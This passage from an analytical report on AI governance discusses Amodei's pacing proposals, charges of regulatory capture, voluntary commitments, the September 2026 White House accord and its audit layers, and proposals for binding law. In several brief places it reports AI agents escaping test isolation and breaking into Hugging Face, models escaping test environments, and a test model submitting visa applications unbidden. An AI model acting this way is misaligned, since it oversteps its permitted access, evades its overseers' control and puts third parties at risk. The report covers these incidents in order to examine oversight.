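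The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes Coxon at more length. He thought many people at OpenAI did not understand the stakes, while those at Anthropic did but felt they had to race because someone less careful might otherwise win. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a company should not take on everyone else's behalf. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

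### Amodei's three steps

Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

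He still thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense. The models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he thought an extra year or two would now be worth far more. The Future of Life Institute could answer that the world would have had three more years to build institutions, which don't depend on how capable a model is.

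Amodei did not propose to halt training. He set out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

**Embedded evaluators.** Each developer would give evaluators from an outside organisation, such as METR, the same kind of ongoing access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety rules, report incidents and examine models during training. Amodei took the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what its competitors did.

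**Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this was legally difficult and needed government support. Competition law is an obstacle because rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly would normally be suspected of running a cartel.

For global coordination, the US and its allies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Meanwhile, Amodei wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and to stop its companies from copying American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

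The steps depend on one another in practice. A company won't slow down if it suspects that its rivals are cheating, so an agreement on speed would have little effect without evaluators inside each company. But evaluators can only report how fast a company is going, so they can't slow it down unless someone else sets a limit.

### Who agreed to what

Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei about pacing and that OpenAI would also adopt the first step, independent evaluators with employee-like access. On the second step, he said only that OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks.

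Musk also endorsed the call, but his qualification removed most of its content. He said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to deploy what they developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei's first worry was about models that a company uses internally to build better ones, and withholding those models from customers would not slow that process. It also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came out of an internal test.

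Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis also expressed support, but mentions a specific commitment only from Altman. Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had made that reading easy by calling for both cooperation and tighter chip controls.

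### What has happened since

Progress has been greatest on evaluators. According to its chief executive, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. The White House accord of 29 September had encouraged similar arrangements across the industry.

There is still no agreed limit on the speed of AI development, although several companies plan a joint standards group. OpenAI said in September that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It also cancelled the release of Astra 6.1, but it could reverse either decision.

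On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which lists five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader measures to control the pace. He also announced that, in the meantime, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

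Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, points out that the 14 days are far fewer than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He imagines that, once AI can fully improve itself, it might take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability, in which case six 14-day waits would add 84 days. The pledge does not stop Anthropic from using its previous model for the same research while it waits.

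The six-week delay is more substantial but still small compared with the acceleration that prompted it. At twice the old pace, roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic, a company that stopped completely for six weeks a year would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it used to make in 92. Anthropic did not stop completely, since it can keep improving existing models while it waits to train the next one.

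Congress has not adopted any of these measures. Besides the FRONTIER Act, its members have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Internationally, the White House has agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help contain an accident, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

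### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of frightening the public to win rules that would harm start-ups. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also raised the charge of regulatory capture. The best way to test this charge is to ask who would lose and who would gain from each rule Amodei proposes.

Small companies would bear little of the cost at first, because Amodei's testing requirement applies only above a threshold of computing power that few of them could afford to reach. But Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time, and eventually wants to base the threshold on what a model can do. Smaller developers could then face rules that large ones already had staff to handle. That might be right for safety, since a small developer's model could be just as dangerous, but it would also favour incumbents.

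Amodei's position on liability is evidence against regulatory capture. He wants states to remain free to go further than the new law in most areas, and he wants people to be able to sue a careless developer even if it has obeyed that law. An established company seeking protection would instead want one weak federal law that overrode state laws and shielded anyone who complied with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on both points, though he is often critical of Anthropic.

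The charge is more plausible for limits on speed. If every company slows down together, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed this. Tighter chip controls and action against copying would also hold back Chinese developers, whose cheap open-weight models compete with Claude.

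Karpf agrees that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom and that regulation could change them, but he doesn't think Amodei should set the pace. Sacks worries that Anthropic will bring about strict rules that hurt its competitors, while Karpf worries that the industry will be allowed to police itself. A law that public officials write and enforce would address Karpf's concern but not Sacks's. A voluntary agreement among the leading companies would be open to both objections.

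Amodei replies that Anthropic has asked for regulation for years despite accusations of hype and regulatory capture. The record partly supports him. Anthropic backed SB 53 when most of the industry wanted lighter rules, but in 2024 it asked California to weaken SB 1047. On balance, capture does not explain his proposals on testing and liability well, but it is a serious concern about any limit on the speed of AI development that the leading companies negotiate among themselves, even if they are all sincere.

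### Telling concern from commercial interest

An executive can fear AI and also profit from saying so. Some kinds of evidence would still help show which motive matters more when the two conflict.

Costly decisions are the most obvious kind of evidence, but their cost is easy to overestimate. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before Amodei's second essay. They rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day he announced the delay, according to Parekh. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or that the proposed law would help Anthropic, but either way the announcement evidently did not hurt the company's value. A longer delay while OpenAI kept training would be much better evidence.

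Seeing what executives ask for when their position in the race changes could also help clarify their motives. Musk called for a pause when he was behind, while Altman asked for licences and Amodei called for pacing when their companies were ahead. If Anthropic fell behind and Amodei still supported limits that would keep it there, commercial interest would be an unlikely reason.

If the warnings were marketing, executives should sound more worried in public than they do among colleagues. Coxon says many executives and senior researchers do the opposite, choosing sensible phrasing for the press and expressing fear in private. His is only one account, but he had left the company and was attacking it, so he had little reason to flatter its leaders. The Public Citizen lawsuit could produce better evidence if it continues long enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal messages.

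A company's dealings with evaluators show whether it will accept a check it can't control. OpenAI chose which week METR could examine, and Anthropic let METR see internal data but redacted much of what METR found. Embedding evaluators would be a real concession if they could publish damaging findings without the company's permission and without losing access for doing so. Without those protections, a developer could present the evaluators' presence as proof of safety and still decide what the public learned.

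### Leaders who warn and keep building

Many nonprofit leaders doubt that the executives' motives matter. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen says the companies are rushing to build more advanced systems "despite endless warnings" about the risks, many of them from the companies' own leaders. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI makes the same complaint and adds that the companies are now handing AI research over to AI. Phil Aroneanu, who founded the Irreplaceable Education Fund, objects to leaving the decision to "a handful of billionaire Big Tech CEOs". His objection would presumably apply even if all of them were sincere.

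When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, some observers praised its openness. But David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, said he would celebrate "when they stop putting my life at risk". Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, criticized governments as much as executives when he said that a corner shop must meet more safety requirements to sell a hot sandwich than OpenAI does to run thousands of agents.

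Amodei defends continuing to develop AI by arguing that if Anthropic stopped, less careful companies or authoritarian states would build the technology anyway, whereas a leading company can push others to adopt better practices. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic for its safety work to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

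This defence has a weakness, which Amodei partly concedes. A company that stays ahead to set an example also speeds up the developers behind it. Every developer can use the same reasoning and believe that it is the careful one. Anthropic could make its promise to stop more credible by stating in advance what evidence would make it stop, and by letting someone outside the company judge whether that evidence had appeared.

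The lawsuit is awkward for executives who warn the public, because their statements help the plaintiffs argue that the companies knew about the danger and continued developing AI anyway. If that argument succeeds, it may force companies to act on their leaders' beliefs, but it will also give company lawyers a good reason to tell executives to stop making public warnings.

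## Voluntary safety commitments and the White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after publishing his essay on pacing, Amodei signed an accord with five other company leaders and President Trump on how AI companies should check their own models. Leading developers had made similar promises to governments in 2023 and 2024. None of these promises carried penalties, but outsiders have since tried to measure how well the companies kept them.

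### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and to reward outsiders who found flaws. The other four commitments were to help people recognise AI-generated content, publish models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

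The commitments took effect immediately and were to last until regulations covered the same subjects, but they set no deadlines. At first they applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a developer that stayed slightly behind the leaders had no obligations under them. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the scope to cover models more powerful than the company's own best model.

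In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In its framework, each company would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk. If it could not keep a model's risk below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

### How well they kept their promises

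Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a company a point only if its documents showed that it had done what it promised.

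The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish information, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves. Some signatories also had few models of their own to protect. The scores are better evidence that the public couldn't check the promises than that companies ignored them. The scores also don't show how much the promises changed what companies did, since companies may have done some of this work anyway, as FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* points out. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked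 the signatories whether they would keep their commitments, and only some said they would.

Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index, using mainly public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models approached specified danger thresholds.

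All four companies had made a similar promise in Seoul. Whether they broke that promise is arguable, because a company that sets its own threshold can also raise it.

Axios printed a reply from only one company, Mistral, which said the index penalised open models. Mistral argued that customers can add their own safety controls to such models, and that it is also risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. This may be a fair complaint about Mistral's grade, but it doesn't address the reviewers' point about other companies' pause commitments.

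Several of the reviewers, such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger, were already prominent critics of the industry, which is a reason for caution about the grades. The finding on pauses depends less on their judgement, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones. It also suggests a limit to voluntary promises, since the companies kept publishing safety documents, which is a small burden, but retreated from the commitment to pause, which could have forced them to give up a product.

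### Government review before release

Trump's first attempt at a voluntary system was Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, which suggested that developers give the federal government their newest models for a 30-day review before releasing them. Semafor reported that he signed it in private and without notice, after some resistance inside the administration. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the order as an apparent reaction to the hacking abilities of new models.

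A developer that refuses a review breaks no law, but the companies that take part have struggled to find out what the government is looking for. On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up the confusion. It kept the resulting rules private, which annoyed smaller developers, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The same day, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and four other Democrats complained of opaque standards and "haphazard" responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026).

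The government could reasonably keep some tests secret, since publishing a detailed test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons might be dangerous. But secret rules favour the companies that took part in the talks, because a small developer can't prepare for a review without knowing what counts as failing.

### What the accord asks for

More than a dozen technology leaders went to the White House on 29 September, and six signed the accord: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and representatives of Microsoft also attended, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Neither company signed, though both had made the 2023 commitments.

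The signatories agreed to four layers of checks, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
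3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord is mostly about testing safeguards rather than testing models, the main focus of the 2023 commitments. The change is sensible after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that models had escaped their test environments. OpenAI had isolated its agents before they broke into Hugging Face, but the isolation failed and staff missed the warnings. A good internal team or auditor might have caught both failures.

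Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, writes that the companies also agreed to embed outside experts in their development work, with the power to blow the whistle. The third layer is weaker because it requires an independent assessment, which an auditor could do in a few visits, and gives the auditor no right to go public.

The accord has no penalties, and it had no deadlines when the leaders signed it. It doesn't define what makes an auditor qualified or independent. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method, so each company can presumably choose and pay its own auditor. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors have to follow common standards and can lose their licences. No equivalent federal system exists for AI auditors. California enacted laws in October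 that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring, but the accord doesn't require companies to use it.

Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring software misses a third of its AI agents' attempts to reach the internet. The auditor tells the board committee, which should make management fix the software. If management leaves it unfixed to avoid delaying a product, and the committee accepts this, the company has broken the accord. But the auditor has no duty to tell anyone else, and even if the government found out, it could not fine the company for breaking the accord.

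### What each company still has to build

NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. All the signatories except perhaps Nvidia should already have had at least part of the first layer on paper, through the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires. The table compares their other arrangements.

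| Company | Relevant arrangements before the December deadlines | Main work left |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An officer who administers its safety framework, a board committee on safety and risk, reviews by METR, embedded evaluators | Give an outside auditor the specific job of checking controls |
| OpenAI | A safety systems team and the charity's Safety and Security Committee | Hire an auditor with broader access than METR had after the Hugging Face attack |
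| Google | Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee | Hire an auditor and give a board committee clear responsibility for frontier models |
| Meta | A published framework | Hire an auditor and assign model safety to an independent board committee |
| xAI | A published framework and a signature on the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice | The same as Meta, within SpaceX's board |
| Nvidia | A new board committee on national security and export controls | Decide which of its models the accord covers, then build or extend all four layers |

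Nvidia fits the accord least well because it mainly sells chips, and the accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models. Wang and colleagues found the same fault in the 2023 commitments, which set identical duties for companies with very different businesses, and recommended tailoring future commitments to each company.

A board committee's ability to check management will also vary by company. OpenAI's can stop a release that management wants. At Meta and SpaceX, even formally independent committee members will depend on Zuckerberg or Musk for their seats.

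### The task force and the first deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its name comes from the term he had ordered agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

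The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It held its first official meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. The meeting produced no proposals for new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on the accord, while Michael would build a system for companies to warn the government of hacks and other incidents. The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

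On 3 December the force met all six signatories and announced dates, which CNA (2026) reports.

| Deadline | Step | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | "Agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | "Agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls | "Committed" |
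| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

The accord is much easier to check than the 2023 commitments because it sets dates. By New Year, a reporter can ask each company who its auditor is. But the accord's wording is weakest on the board committee, the only one of the four layers with authority over the chief executive.

The order of the steps is also awkward, because companies must hire an auditor a month before they have minimum standards for it to check. The auditor could use that month to help write good standards, but it would then be judging controls against rules it helped write. Four weeks is also a short time to find a qualified auditor, so companies may turn to organisations they already work with.

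### A standards body and the Paris Call

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and three of them had already started planning an organisation that could do this. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Unnamed people quoted in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* said the companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, and hope to launch it by early 2027.

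They had first wanted a body with federal oversight. 李 (2026) writes in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese-language account of the report, that the White House drafted an order to create one, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves.

SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier promises, and accredit auditors. Its accreditation work could supply some of what the accord lacks. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be among the first companies it assessed, so some people in the industry worry that SAFA could shut competitors out of writing the standards.

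SAFA's planners are modeling it on FINRA, the self-regulator for American stockbrokers. FINRA can discipline brokers because federal law requires most of them to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. SAFA would have neither mandatory membership nor a federal supervisor, and nobody has said what it could do to a member that broke its rules, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Without a law requiring companies to join, a company that disliked a ruling could leave.

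Finding independent staff may be hard too. People under consideration as scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, though the group may not have approached them. Barnes could end up advising the body that accredits her own organisation. Crowell & Moring adds that joint standard-setting may raise competition concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination on pacing.

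Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The accord accommodates his position because it starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and its promise of regular meetings doesn't oblige anyone to accept a common standard.

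On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The US and China did not sign. Because the Paris Call and the White House accord were both voluntary, companies could choose which to join and how to keep their promises. Of the two, Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, while Google and Meta signed only the White House accord.

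### What a voluntary promise can achieve

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, praised the accord as "far better than waiting years" for an international agreement that would probably never happen. An international agreement is a weak alternative to compare it with, but Congress has also been slow. If the companies meet their deadlines, they will have outside auditors about a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins in 2028.

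Voluntary commitments can also become law. Companies wrote the first safety frameworks voluntarily, and California later required large developers to publish and follow theirs. CNA reports that the accord's signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations". OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* likewise treats earlier White House commitments as building blocks for federal rules. Lawmakers could learn from a year of voluntary audits which checks find real problems.

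A company that lies about keeping a promise may break existing law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and Ferguson has opened an investigation of several AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company that announced an auditor had approved its controls, when the auditor had found them failing, would be an obvious target for enforcement. California's suit against OpenAI includes a claim that the company misled the public about its testing. The fourth layer could also matter in court, because directors who read an auditor's warning and ignore it risk breaching their oversight duty.

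These legal risks are useful but narrow. It would be hard to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the accord's word for them. A company can also withdraw a promise openly without deceiving anyone, as several did with their commitments to pause. Federal enforcement would depend partly on Ferguson, who, as a leader of the force, reports to the president who negotiated the accord.

### The case for binding rules

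Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". Mitch Jones of Food & Water Action, which campaigns against data centres, compared it to hiring an arsonist as a firefighter. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that the race between developers drives them to make unsafe decisions, which harm the American people. He said that only legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in that race would reduce the harm. An internal audit can reveal that a company is taking a risk, but it doesn't make the risk more expensive or slow the company's rivals.

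Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew they would not be enough and so followed them with an executive order. Trump rescinded that order. Buchanan has consulted for Anthropic, but his view is notable because he is criticising reliance on the kind of promise he helped create.

In July, Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would require government testing of the most advanced models (Curi, 2026, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*). He calls talk of human extinction "over the top", but worries that swarms of agents could take over a bank, a water system or a hospital. He told Reuters that Congress should set safety standards by the end of 2026, and he criticised a bipartisan bill backed by Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar for concentrating on reports after an incident (The Straits Times, *'I'm not a doomer'*).

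On the day of the accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass another of his bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. Cruz blocked it by objecting, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The timing is consistent with the suspicion that voluntary promises give politicians an excuse not to legislate, but doesn't prove it, because Cruz was backing a different AI bill and bills brought up this way often fail on a single objection.

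The draft Great American AI Act would have been much stronger than the voluntary accord, which does not fine companies that ignore it. The draft act would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

One practical weakness of Warner's plan is the limited capacity of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre already tests some models, but ETV Bharat reports that people in the industry doubt it has the money or expertise to examine the most complex ones. These people have an interest in that view, since their companies would prefer to run their own standards body, but Sanger also describes the centre as a minor participant compared with its British counterpart. Compulsory testing would need a much larger budget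 as well as a new law. Until Congress provides both, the accord's auditors may be the only outsiders checking some companies' controls. A later law could require those auditors to report to the government as well as to the board.
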